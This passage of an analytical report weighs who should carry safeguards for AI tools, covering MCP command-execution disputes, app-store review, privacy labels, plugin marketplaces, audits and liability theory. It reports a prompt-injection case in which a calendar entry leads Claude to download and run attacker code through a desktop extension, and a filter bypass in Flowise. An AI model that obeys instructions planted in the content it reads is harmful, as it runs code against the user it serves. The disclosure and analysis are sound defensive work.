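A kit that starts local programs has to run commands. It receives only a piece of text, which doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger typed it. The application that collected the text is better placed to identify the source.

Hirschberg (2026), a co-founder of the security company ARMO, makes the fullest version of this argument in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. He accepts that the faults in the individual products were real, but points out that many everyday programming tools also take a command from a file and run it. The package manager npm runs install scripts that come with packages. Git, which manages versions of code, runs scripts called hooks, and Jupyter, a program for data analysis, starts its language engines from a file much like MCP's. In his view, the vulnerability arises where untrusted input reaches such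 a command, as happened in LangFlow and the others.

Flowise's developers had permitted only a few programs and removed special characters, but OX got past this in one step because one of the permitted programs could run other commands. Flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers cannot handle the responsibility Anthropic gives them. The bypass is also evidence against OX's proposal to filter commands in the official kit, since that filter could have the same flaw. But the kit's maintainers could fix it once for everybody, whereas each developer now has to find it separately. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggested a fix might break things that users rely on.

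Hirschberg's comparison with npm is weaker as a defence of the default. He reports that in late 2025 a worm used npm's install scripts to spread through more than 795 packages, and he recommends a rival, pnpm, which lets users list the packages they trust. So programmers have tolerated the risk in npm, but it has caused harm. He also says in MCP's favour that users are asked to approve each server and restart the application. Claude Desktop and Cursor may require this, but of the 12 products with CVE numbers, only Windsurf is a coding tool of that kind, and it was the one that OX could attack without the user approving anything.

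Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, partly agreed with both sides. He told Muncaster that the problem looks more like a failure to check input in the applications than a bug in the protocol. But he also expected mistakes to persist for years, because thousands of separate places need to be fixed.

### Testing OX's proposals against ordinary use

Flyingpenguin and SecurityWeek each list four changes that OX wanted. Both lists include an opt-in flag and checks by marketplaces. Flyingpenguin also lists a filter on commands and a rule about manifests, which are files that describe how to start a server. SecurityWeek instead lists a sandbox and an end to unchecked stdio connections. In its technical post, OX suggests a list of commands that the developer approves in advance.

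| Proposal | Effect on legitimate use | Effect on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| An opt-in flag for running arbitrary commands | Developers who need this add a line of code | Stops attacks where the developer never meant to accept commands |
| A list of complete commands approved by the developer | Suits products with a fixed set of servers, but users can't add their own | Stops most attacks through settings pages |
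| A default ban on risky programs, such as command shells | Breaks servers that start from a shell script | Limited, because permitted programs such as Python can do the same damage |
| Starting servers only from a manifest | Existing local servers need a manifest | Depends on whether an attacker can write or replace the manifest |
| A sandbox around each command | Tools that work on local files need exceptions | Limits the damage |
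| Signed manifests and verified publishers in marketplaces | None for private servers | Helps against malicious listings, but not open settings pages |

The opt-in flag would barely have affected legitimate use. A desktop application that lets people install any server would set it once. DocsGPT and Letta AI would have benefited most, because their websites never offered local servers. Their developers would have had little reason to set the flag, and without it the hidden option would have produced an error.

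The flag would have helped LangFlow less, because LangFlow's settings page let users enter commands by design and its developers would probably have switched the flag on. LangFlow needed a login, and Anthropic could not add one to another company's product.

Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against a ban on risky programs but much weaker against the flag. In its quoted replies, Anthropic defends the design as a whole and never mentions the flag. Adding one would have broken some existing software until the developers updated it. That is a real drawback for a widely used kit, though a kit can print a warning for several versions before it starts rejecting commands.

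Hirschberg suggests another change that would keep legitimate use intact, based on a tool called direnv. It asks the user to approve a settings file, records the file's hash, and asks again if anyone edits the file. In MCP, this would help against Windsurf's problem, in which the assistant rewrote its own settings. Hirschberg considers that danger new because older tools assume that a person has read the file before the software runs it. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that most coding tools already ask before changing MCP settings. OX adds in its advisory that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains, so the prompt would have to show the new command.

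### Claude Desktop extensions and Anthropic's threat model

Claude Desktop extensions are MCP servers that users install on their own computers with one click. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that a calendar entry could make Claude run an attacker's code through these extensions.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has connected Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run programs. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One entry, titled "Task Management", contains instructions to download some code and run it, written without hidden text or clever wording. Claude treats the user's request as permission and follows the instructions.

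Unlike browser add-ons, these extensions do not run inside a sandbox. LayerX writes that they have "full system privileges", while Anthropic says they have whatever access the user's own permissions allow. The difference matters little for most people, because their own account can access their documents and saved passwords.

The written rule in this case was the consent principle in MCP's specification, and the two companies disagreed about whether the user had consented. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports Anthropic's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks that the product should withstand. A spokesperson said that the user must have installed the tools on purpose and given them permission to run without prompts. In an email to Security Boulevard, quoted in *Flaw in Anthropic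 Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic added that users' configuration choices and their system's existing controls define the security boundary.

LayerX had written that a tool that runs code should never receive calendar data without the user's informed consent "at minimum once". Anthropic could answer that the user had consented once, when switching off the prompts for that tool. But users who do this are probably thinking of their own requests. They have not agreed to let anyone who can send them a calendar invitation choose what the tool runs, and probably few realise that the setting allows this.

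Anthropic still has a reasonable point about the severity. LayerX's researcher, Roy Paz, gave the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard scale, and called the attack "zero-click". That score assumes that the victim does not have to do anything, but here the victim has to install a tool that runs programs, let it run without asking permission, and then give Claude a vague instruction at the right moment. LayerX's count of more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions does not show how many people met all these conditions.

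Outside experts disagreed along much the same lines as the two companies. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that companies should control which extensions their staff install, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber answered the wider claim that agents simply work this way by saying that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped the desktop extensions without one.

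Paz told CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet prompted the user for permission before going beyond the user's instruction. This is evidence that a prompt is feasible, but the comparison is uneven. A LayerX colleague explained that most rival products work inside a browser and have no direct access to the computer's files. It is also unclear whether Paz had switched off prompts in those products, as he would have had to in Claude.

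Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw "at this time", according to LayerX. Paz expected a repair to take weeks and require a full redesign. A smaller change might have stopped this particular attack, such as asking the user again before running code if Claude has just read text from an outside source. The user would then see the command, although someone who had deliberately turned the prompts off might be annoyed.

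The user would see a dialog before the attacker's code ran if Claude Desktop now applies the directory checklist's rule on destructive tools to an extension that runs programs, and if the publisher has labelled the tool correctly. Anthropic has not linked that rule to LayerX's report.

### Why disputed cases are a poor sample

In both 2026 disputes, the companies largely agreed on what the software did but disagreed on whether it was a vulnerability. The definition can change how many tools count as vulnerable. OX Security counted five coding tools: Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. If tools that ask the user first are excluded, only Windsurf remains.

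An operator can also accept responsibility for a fault without treating each report of it as a new discovery. In November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool (Willison, 2025). Researchers could not earn a reward for reporting them. Google said it was working on fixes, but at that time Antigravity users were no safer than users of Claude Desktop.

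As with the planted submissions, the published cases lean towards failures, and researchers seldom list the products that passed. Rehberger did not report how many of the 51 plugins he had tried. OX made more than 30 disclosures but did not say how many products it had checked without finding the fault. LayerX demonstrated a single combination of tools. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these cases. Disputes over responsibility also attract more attention than faults that an operator quietly fixes, so refusals probably look more common than they are.

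Like OX, most of the others had commercial interests. LayerX sells browser security, Hirschberg's company sells the kind of monitoring he recommends, and flyingpenguin's author promotes his own secure gateway for agents. These interests differ, which makes the points they agree on slightly more credible. Hirschberg had a strong incentive to find a mistake in OX's technical work, but he called the research real and objected to the framing.

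Few real victims appear in these reports. The clearest case is the Reddit user whose ChatGPT posted to GitHub, apparently with no attacker involved. Thefts may have gone unnoticed, especially in 2023, when users had few ways to see what a plugin had sent. A platform operator with records of tool calls could look for such thefts, for instance by finding cases where a model read an outside page and then immediately changed something in the user's account.

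## App store review and outside audits

Apple and Google had reviewed outside developers' software for more than a decade before OpenAI launched its first plugins. They also have more access than most AI directories, because app developers submit the program itself, while the publisher of a remote MCP server submits only an address. The phone's operating system also keeps apps separate from each other and asks the user before an app reads contacts or location. If the app stores still fail to enforce a rule, an AI directory with less access will probably struggle to enforce it too.

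### How Apple and Google review an app

A developer uploads an iPhone app with a description, answers to privacy questions, and information for an age rating. Apple reviews every new app and every update. Its software compares the app with others, looks for malicious patterns, and flags suspicious changes in updates, so human reviewers can concentrate on the harder cases. A developer whose app fails can correct and resubmit it, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Apple can also remove an app later or close the developer's account.

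Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives the results for 2025.

| Apple's review in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | More than 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | More than 2 million (about 22%) |
| Rejected for privacy violations | More than 443,000 |
| Rejected as spam, copies or misleading | More than 371,000 |
| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | More than 22,000 |
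| Listed apps removed for changing after review | Nearly 59,000 |

Apple processed about 25,000 submissions a day, so an average app can't have received much of a reviewer's time. A quick review seems to miss apps that later turn fraudulent. The last two rows show that Apple removed more than twice as many apps for turning fraudulent after approval as it rejected for hiding a feature beforehand. The two categories don't match exactly, but many of the removed apps had started out as harmless puzzles or calculators. Reviewing every update doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can switch on a new function from a server without updating the app.

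Google's process is similar. Before submitting an app, a developer can run automated checks for common faults such as broken links to privacy policies, which researchers found in many of OpenAI's custom chatbots. In 2025, Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies (Google, 2026). It runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes, uses generative AI to help its human reviewers, and checks apps again after publication. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compares the totals with those of earlier years.

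| Year | Apps blocked | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | More than 80,000 |

Google credits identity checks and its other entry requirements with discouraging bad developers, which would explain the fall in its totals. But the totals would also fall if Google caught a smaller share of bad apps, or if the new pre-submission checks led honest developers to fix faults that Google would otherwise have counted. Google doesn't say how many apps it reviewed, and neither company estimates how many bad apps got through.

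Google also scans apps after installation through Play Protect, which is built into Android and checks even apps from outside the store. In 2025 a related feature blocked 266 million risky installation attempts.

### Apple's and Google's rules on AI

ArshTechPro's *Apple Silently Regulated Third-Party AI* reports that on 13 November 2025 Apple added AI companies to its rule on sharing personal data. Cult of Mac quotes the new wording, which requires developers to disclose where they share personal data, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first.

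Apple does reject apps under this rule. In *Guidelines 5.1.1(i) Help Needed*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains of submitting an app "what seems like a dozen times". The reviewers wanted the app to disclose what data it would send and to whom, and to ask the user's permission. They also wanted the privacy policy to cover the data. In *iOS App Review*, a second developer describes getting the same reply after several attempts to fix the problem.

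Reviewers can check for a permission screen by opening the app, so this is one of the easier rules to enforce. It is harder to catch a developer who hides the use of an AI service, because the app can send a user's question to the developer's own server, which can then pass it to an AI company without Apple seeing. Apple tells developers in its rejection notice that the app "appears to share" data with an AI service, so reviewers may be inferring this from what the app does or how the developer describes it. The two complaints come only from developers Apple caught.

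Google Play relies more than Apple on what developers declare. QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide from a software testing company, explains that developers declare data sharing in a form called Data safety, and that Google can act when it finds a mismatch between the form and the app. An accurate declaration can become false if the developer later adds an AI feature. Apple's approach lets users refuse just before their data is shared.

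Google has had a separate policy on AI-generated content since early 2024. Apps that generate text, images or other content must not produce material that Google forbids, and users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app. A reviewer can quickly check for the report button but has to send the app a series of requests to find out what it will generate.

### Apps that undress people in photos

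In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, tried such requests. Its *Broken Promises* describes how it searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the apps that came up, along with others from a list that CNBC supplied. The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a naked body.

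Google's store policy already banned apps that "claim to undress people", and Apple's banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The project nevertheless found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing, including 38 that were in both.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project ran a more systematic test and published it as *Dangerous by Design*. The testers used new accounts to enter seven search terms in each store, and tried the top ten apps for each term.

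| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| January: apps that could undress women | 47 | 55 |
| Removed soon afterwards | 28 | 31 |
| April: different apps in the search results | 46 | 49 |
| Apps among them that could undress women | 18 (39.1%) | 20 (40.8%) |
| Removed soon afterwards | 15 | 7 |

The 40% is a share of the apps that someone looking for this function would find, not of the whole store. The project also counted apps that produced only bikini pictures, which not everyone thinks the rules prohibit. A lawyer for one app, Reface, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. The apps in the April test had 483 million downloads, but many are general photo editors, and the number doesn't show how many people used them to undress someone.

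The difficulty of review still seems a poor explanation for the result, because the testers found the apps by typing "nudify" into the stores' own search boxes. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more of the apps. Both companies asked the project for its list before removing anything in January.

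Some developers could have fixed the problem easily. The app AI Dress Up detected a nude picture, blurred it and displayed a warning, but let the user tap to reveal it. Its maker, Bizo Mobile, released a stricter Android version the day it replied to the project. DreamFace made a topless video in January. It would not make one in April, but it would still put the woman in a bikini.

In another case, Grok's own app refused the testers' requests to undress a woman, but an app then called Uncensored AI, which generated its images with Grok, produced a topless picture when asked. Its developer told the project, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", and tightened the moderation settings. xAI, the company behind Grok, had apparently applied a safeguard in its own app but left it to the developer to add one to Uncensored AI.

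Academic researchers found a higher failure rate among face-swap apps. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that a team from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of them by hand. Of these, 109 (70%) could create nude images of people without their consent, and 16 more refused only some of the attempts. The remaining 30 apparently refused every time, which suggests that developers can build a face-swap app with a working safeguard.

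More removals came after outside pressure. In July, TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reported that David Chiu, a city official, had demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reported that Apple then removed several.

In October Apple also rewrote its rules to require developers to actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). A new guideline covers apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and later reveal a function for making such images. Apple calls this tactic "bait-and-switch" in a statement reproduced in *Apple updates guidelines to ban nudify apps masquerading as regular apps*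 (2026). A developer who uses it can lose both the app and access to Apple's developer programme.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, objects that Apple's rules already prohibited these apps. She directs campaigns for UltraViolet, a group that wants state attorneys general to act against the stores. Her objection is fair about the ban itself, but expulsion could deter a developer who would otherwise upload the same app under a new name.

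The new guideline did not clear out the apps already in the store. About two weeks later, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake function after installation. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps. Because the total of more than 400 includes websites, Apple did not necessarily leave hundreds of apps up.

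Sherman also cites a later Tech Transparency Project estimate that the two stores made $3.9 billion from "nudify" apps. She counts Grok as one of these apps, though the project had left it out in April because its app refused the requests. The apps in the April test had lifetime revenue of $122 million, so most of the $3.9 billion probably comes from products that people mainly use for something else.

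### Privacy labels compared with what apps send

Both stores ask developers to declare what data an app collects, and both show the answers to users before they install it. Researchers can check these answers by watching what an app sends over the internet.

In 2022, Simon Koch and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig compared the privacy labels of 1,687 apps from Apple's German store with the data the apps sent. They put recognisable data on test phones, opened each app without interacting with it further, and recorded its traffic. At least 276 of the apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The researchers concluded that Apple had not checked whether the labels were correct when it approved the apps.

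The real share was probably higher, since an app may send much more data once somebody signs in and starts using it. But Apple's definition of "collect" excludes data that a developer uses only to answer a request and doesn't keep. Traffic shows that data left the phone but not how long the developer stored it, so some of the 276 labels may have been defensible.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a better-known study of Google's labels in 2023. It compared the Data safety forms of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and rated 16 of the forms "poor" and 15 "needs improvement", together nearly 80%. TikTok and Twitter, for example, had declared in their forms that they shared no data with third parties, while their policies described sharing it with advertisers.

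Google called the method flawed, objecting that a company's privacy policy may cover several products while the form covers one app. That objection weakens the 80% figure, because a policy can mention data that a particular app never handles. Mozilla also compared documents without observing what the apps did. Koch's team measured the traffic and found a much lower rate, although the two studies covered different stores and used different tests.

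Apple or Google could repeat the traffic test, since they already run apps during review. With a remote MCP server, the test would record only what the host application sends to it.

### AI plugins for workplace software

The marketplaces for workplace software resemble AI directories more closely, because much of a plugin's code runs on the developer's servers. In *Unveiling AI-Driven Web Applications*, Wan, Liu and colleagues collected plugins from the marketplaces of Microsoft, Google Workspace, GitHub, Slack and Zoom and identified 6,170 that used AI. They write that these marketplaces mainly check a plugin's function, description, privacy policy and basic eligibility, and do not require an in-depth security audit.

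The team tested the plugins against standards drawn from EU and Chinese regulation and from research on AI safety. A language model checked whether the descriptions disclosed the use of AI and whether they named the training data or the model. For Microsoft, Google Workspace and Slack, a program also opened plugins and entered undisguised harmful requests. The team counted any answer other than a refusal as unsafe.

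| Marketplace | AI plugins | Did not disclose AI | Did not name data or model | Gave unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5,274 | 29.58% | 43.86% | 0.09% |
| Google Workspace | 261 | 6.13% | 29.12% | 8.05% |
| GitHub | 236 | 16.95% | 56.36% | Not tested |
| Slack | 160 | 3.75% | 56.88% | 2.50% |
| Zoom | 239 | 7.11% | 56.90% | Not tested |

These figures can't be used to rank the marketplaces because the researchers chose the plugins in two different ways. They found the Google and Zoom plugins by searching descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", so most of those plugins were bound to pass the disclosure test. They took the Microsoft and GitHub plugins from the marketplaces' own AI categories, where a plugin could fail because its description didn't mention AI, even though a user would have found it under "AI Apps & Agents".

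Wan and colleagues report that Slack requires every developer to fill in a field disclosing the use of AI, and they took Slack's low figure from that field. Almost all developers seem to answer when the question is compulsory, but as with tool annotations, their answers may be false.

Only 30 plugins gave unsafe answers: 21 at Google Workspace, five at Microsoft and four at Slack. The percentages count every AI plugin in a marketplace as tested, so any plugin the program couldn't open or operate would lower the rate. That probably matters most for Microsoft, where 0.09% of 5,274 plugins seems implausibly low next to the other two rates. The results also don't show how many plugins broke a marketplace's own rules, because the researchers used a different standard. For example, a plugin that doesn't name its training data may follow every rule that Microsoft or Slack has written for it.

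User reviews described more ordinary problems. Among 1,440 complaints about plugins for Microsoft and Google products, 296 concerned prices and subscriptions. One customer had cancelled three times and was still paying. The study classes all such complaints as "malware", which stretches the word, but a marketplace receives them for free and can use them to choose which plugins to test again.

### Microsoft's three steps

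A platform operator can also have an outsider check the developer. Microsoft does this for apps that connect to Microsoft 365, its suite of office software, and offers three levels of review.

| Level | What the publisher does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | Proves which organisation it is | Microsoft |
| Publisher attestation | Answers a questionnaire about security and data handling | Nobody; Microsoft publishes the answers |
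| Microsoft 365 Certification | Provides evidence and has the app tested | An independent assessor, every year |

For certification, the assessor looks at how the publisher secures the app, runs its systems and handles data. The evidence includes a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Microsoft has not charged publishers for the assessment and has offered to pay for a penetration test of limited length, but collecting the evidence can take a small company weeks. An app can be listed without certification.

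Verification has a practical effect because Microsoft checks it when users sign in to an app. Since late 2020, users have generally needed an administrator's approval to give newly registered apps from unverified publishers more than basic access to their accounts. This is runtime enforcement, and it depends on Microsoft identifying publishers correctly.

In 2022, makers of malicious apps got past that check and obtained verified status by impersonating real companies. The security company Proofpoint found the apps, and Microsoft disabled them and the accounts behind them. For the victims, the badge may have been worse than no badge, since it removed a reason to be suspicious.

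There is little public evidence on whether certified apps cause fewer security incidents than others. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because a company with good security has less to fear from an assessor, so it is more likely to apply for certification.

### Google's compulsory assessment for Gmail data

Google requires an outside security assessment for some apps, depending on the data they can access. It classes most permissions to read or change a user's Gmail messages as "restricted". A developer who asks ordinary users for one of these permissions, and whose servers store or transmit the messages, must pass an assessment by a Google-approved laboratory. The developer pays for the assessment and must repeat it every year to keep the access. An app that handles the mail only on the user's device doesn't need one.

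Google announced the requirement in October 2018, with assessments to begin in 2019. Early assessments included attempts to break into the developer's systems and a review of how the developer would delete users' data and respond to a breach. Google has since moved to a common set of tests called the Cloud Application Security Assessment, which draws on a public standard for web security. The depth of testing depends on the risk.

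This enforces the requirement more strongly than a badge does. If the developer doesn't pass, Google can refuse the permission, and the app can't read the mail. Google can block access without inspecting the developer's server because the mail is on Google's own machines.

Some developers reduced the data they collected. In March 2019, IFTTT, a service that links other online services, dropped most of its Gmail features after Google tightened its rules. Users lost automations they liked, but one fewer company had continuing access to their mail. It is less clear how far the assessments have reduced breaches. To show that, Google would need to publish incidents at assessed apps and at comparable apps from before the requirement.

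### Audits in AI directories

The published rules for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Cursor's directories describe checks by the companies themselves and do not require an outside audit for listing. Anthropic says its Verified label is not a security audit.

A tool may still need an audit because of the data it uses. If the invented "clean_up_inbox" accessed Gmail from its publisher's server, the publisher would need Google's assessment wherever the tool was listed. The laboratory would look for ways to break into the server and steal mail. It might not notice that the publisher had labelled a delete function read-only, because a tool can be secure against outsiders and still delete its user's mail without asking.

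AI companies also publish little about safety testing of their own agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which a team led by Leon Staufer published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents, mostly through public documents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

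The index measures disclosure, so some of the 25 companies may have tested their agents carefully and kept the results private. A customer choosing an agent can't tell these companies from the ones that did no testing.

Staufer's team also found that several companies share responsibility. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and other companies add the tools, instructions and interface. A safety test of the model therefore covers only part of the product, as with the image app that used Grok.

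### Cost, paperwork and the auditor's fee

Small developers have a good case against expensive audits. When Google announced its Gmail requirement, it estimated that an assessment would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. A student who had written a free mail tool could not afford that, though a company with a million paying customers could. Some laboratories have since offered the lightest assessment for less than $1,000, which shows that the price depends heavily on how much the platform operator asks them to test.

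The operator could also pay for the audits. Auditing all of the roughly 950 servers that Anthropic listed in July would cost about $1 million a year at $1,000 each, or $14 million at $15,000 each. Google's approach would lower the cost by requiring audits only for tools that reach sensitive data, which would exempt a tool that looks up train times.

A second objection is that audits often examine paperwork. An assessor may confirm that a company has a policy on deleting customer data without testing whether the data is actually deleted. A certificate also reflects only the date of the audit. With yearly audits, a harmful change would last an average of six months before the next one.

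Both weaknesses can be avoided. The Tech Transparency Project tested image apps by giving them pictures and looking at the results, using only free features. An auditor could similarly run a mail tool on a test mailbox, repeat the test every week with a script, and do slower work, such as interviews and penetration tests, once a year.

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit are harder to deal with. TRUSTe, a US company, sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck them every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged TRUSTe with skipping the yearly check more than 1,000 times. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, had earlier found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn away paying customers.

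Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a remedy in a two-year trial with 473 factories. In one group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in the group cut their pollution.

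Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a mail tool, so the effect might be smaller for software. But a directory could copy the arrangement fairly easily by charging a listing fee that varies with the publisher's size, choosing the auditor itself, and retesting some of the tools that passed. Under Google's scheme, the developer still chooses and pays one of the approved laboratories, which gives laboratories a reason to be known as quick and easy to pass.

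## Arguments and law on who should carry the safeguard

Outside audits, scanners, confirmation dialogs and human review all cost money, but without safeguards someone has to pay for the damage. Lawyers and economists argued over this tradeoff long before AI platforms existed, mostly in cases of accidents, pollution and fraud. Their arguments apply fairly well to AI tools that cause harm, such as one that deletes its user's mail.

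### Why the platform operator might carry it

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked how a legal system should choose between people whose interests conflict. On efficiency grounds, they wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. For accidents and pollution, this suggests that whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply should pay for the harm. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm.

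The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply, known as the cheapest avoider, is not necessarily the one that made the mistake. A tool publisher who labels a delete function "read-only" is at fault, but the company that makes the host application may be able to prevent the loss more cheaply, because one change to its software makes a dialog appear for every publisher's tools.

Often nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the costs on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. OpenAI can change its terms for every plugin publisher at once and remove those who refuse. A thousand publishers would find it much harder to band together and pay OpenAI for a better dialog, and their users would find it harder still. By this reasoning, the operator should pay in doubtful cases.

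*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned the idea into a test for courts, based on who was better placed to compare the costs and then act on the comparison. The ability to act matters for AI tools because a user who has read that labels may be false still can't inspect the code on a publisher's server.

A different argument starts from the operator's power to refuse. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for making people liable who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but can disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who won't sign false accounts, for example, can stop a company from using them to sell shares.

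Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability works when four conditions are met: ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act, the wrongdoer can't get around the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. AI directories meet some of these conditions better than others. Penalties do little to deter an anonymous publisher of password-stealing skills. Operators have some reason to keep such skills out, but they also profit from a large directory, because more tools make the assistant more useful.

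The third condition is harder to meet. Google's rule for Gmail data meets it, but Anthropic's directory does not, because a publisher Anthropic rejects can still reach users in other ways. Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the violation, since a missing label costs far less to detect than a harmful change on a remote server.

An operator also has information that no single developer has. If the same hidden instruction appears in fifty products, each developer may dismiss its own case as an accident, but the operator could notice the pattern.

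Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, points out that theories of securities fraud usually assumed a single gatekeeper, although several interdependent gatekeepers work on the same deal. The mailbox example also has several gatekeepers, and each might leave the problem to another. Making each liable for its own check would reduce that temptation but duplicate some of the checking.

Governments already rely on large companies to police third parties. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes laws that require companies to reserve a right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and to pressure or punish those who break the rules. Van Loo thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with small budgets, but warns that a badly designed system creates unaccountable private authority.

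### Why the developer might carry it

Developers usually know more about their users than the platform does. A developer building a mail assistant for a law firm may know that staff must keep certain messages for years, so the assistant should have no delete function at all. Another developer's customers may want to delete thousands of old newsletters without confirming each one. A platform-wide rule that the assistant must always ask before deleting is too weak for the law firm and too strict for the newsletter customers.

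Network engineers have a well-known version of this argument. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers how to move a file safely between computers. The network can check each piece of data as it travels, but the file may also be damaged on a disk, or when a program copies it. The receiving program therefore has to read the file back from the disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and have it compared with the original's. Since the program needs this final check anyway, making the network extraordinarily reliable adds little.

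Saltzer and colleagues list two other drawbacks of building a function into a shared layer. Applications that don't need the function still incur its overhead, and the shared layer may lack information that the application has.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T. in which programmers assumed that transfers across several networks were reliable because the machines linking the networks checked data on each stage of the journey. The check did not cover copying inside a machine, and one machine swapped two bytes about once in every million it copied. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand. Tool publishers make a similar mistake when they leave out a confirmation step because they assume that every host application has one.

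The end-to-end argument has two limits here. First, the people at both ends of the file example want the transfer to succeed, whereas a dishonest publisher wants the safeguard to fail. Saltzer and colleagues accept that a network may encrypt all traffic automatically to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, even though this doesn't replace the application's own encryption. Second, the publisher may not be the relevant "end", because the host application is closer to the user and can ask what the user wants. For confirmation dialogs, the argument supports moving the duty out of the protocol, but it supports giving that duty to the host application at least as much as to the tool.

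Cloud computing companies have tried to divide duties explicitly. AWS's *Shared responsibility* page distinguishes security "of" the cloud, Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, the customer's. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, look after the applications on it and configure the firewall Amazon supplies. The division varies with the service. GÉANT's *Fundamental cloud security concepts part 4 shared responsibility model* explains that even when the provider manages the whole application, the customer is responsible for permissions and auditing.

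The same principle would give OpenAI most of the duties for a custom GPT, which it hosted almost entirely, and fewer for a product that an integrator builds on its API. Publishing the division of duties would also give developers the "security contract" that Johann Rehberger asked for in 2023. But a cloud customer normally has someone on staff who can read such a document and act on it, while the person whose mail disappears never agreed to the division and may not know it exists.

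The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and NVIDIA. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) tells server developers to give each tool one clear purpose and never to rely on the model to check inputs or enforce limits. It tells organisations that deploy MCP to keep a list of approved servers and verify their signatures. The document notes that host applications generally let users turn off confirmation prompts, and suggests that organisations either lock the setting or use servers that ask for confirmation themselves. It also says that safety shouldn't rest solely on the user, who may not understand the prompts and can tire of them. This advice is sensible for a company with an IT department, but a private user has no administrator to lock the setting.

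Central control also gives the platform operator more power over its competitors. When Epic Games sued Apple over its control of iPhone apps, Apple defended that control partly on security grounds. If OpenAI or Anthropic rejects a developer, citing safety, the developer may struggle to tell whether the real reason was commercial. Strict central rules also favour large developers, who can afford staff to handle reviews and appeals.

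### An invented example with costs

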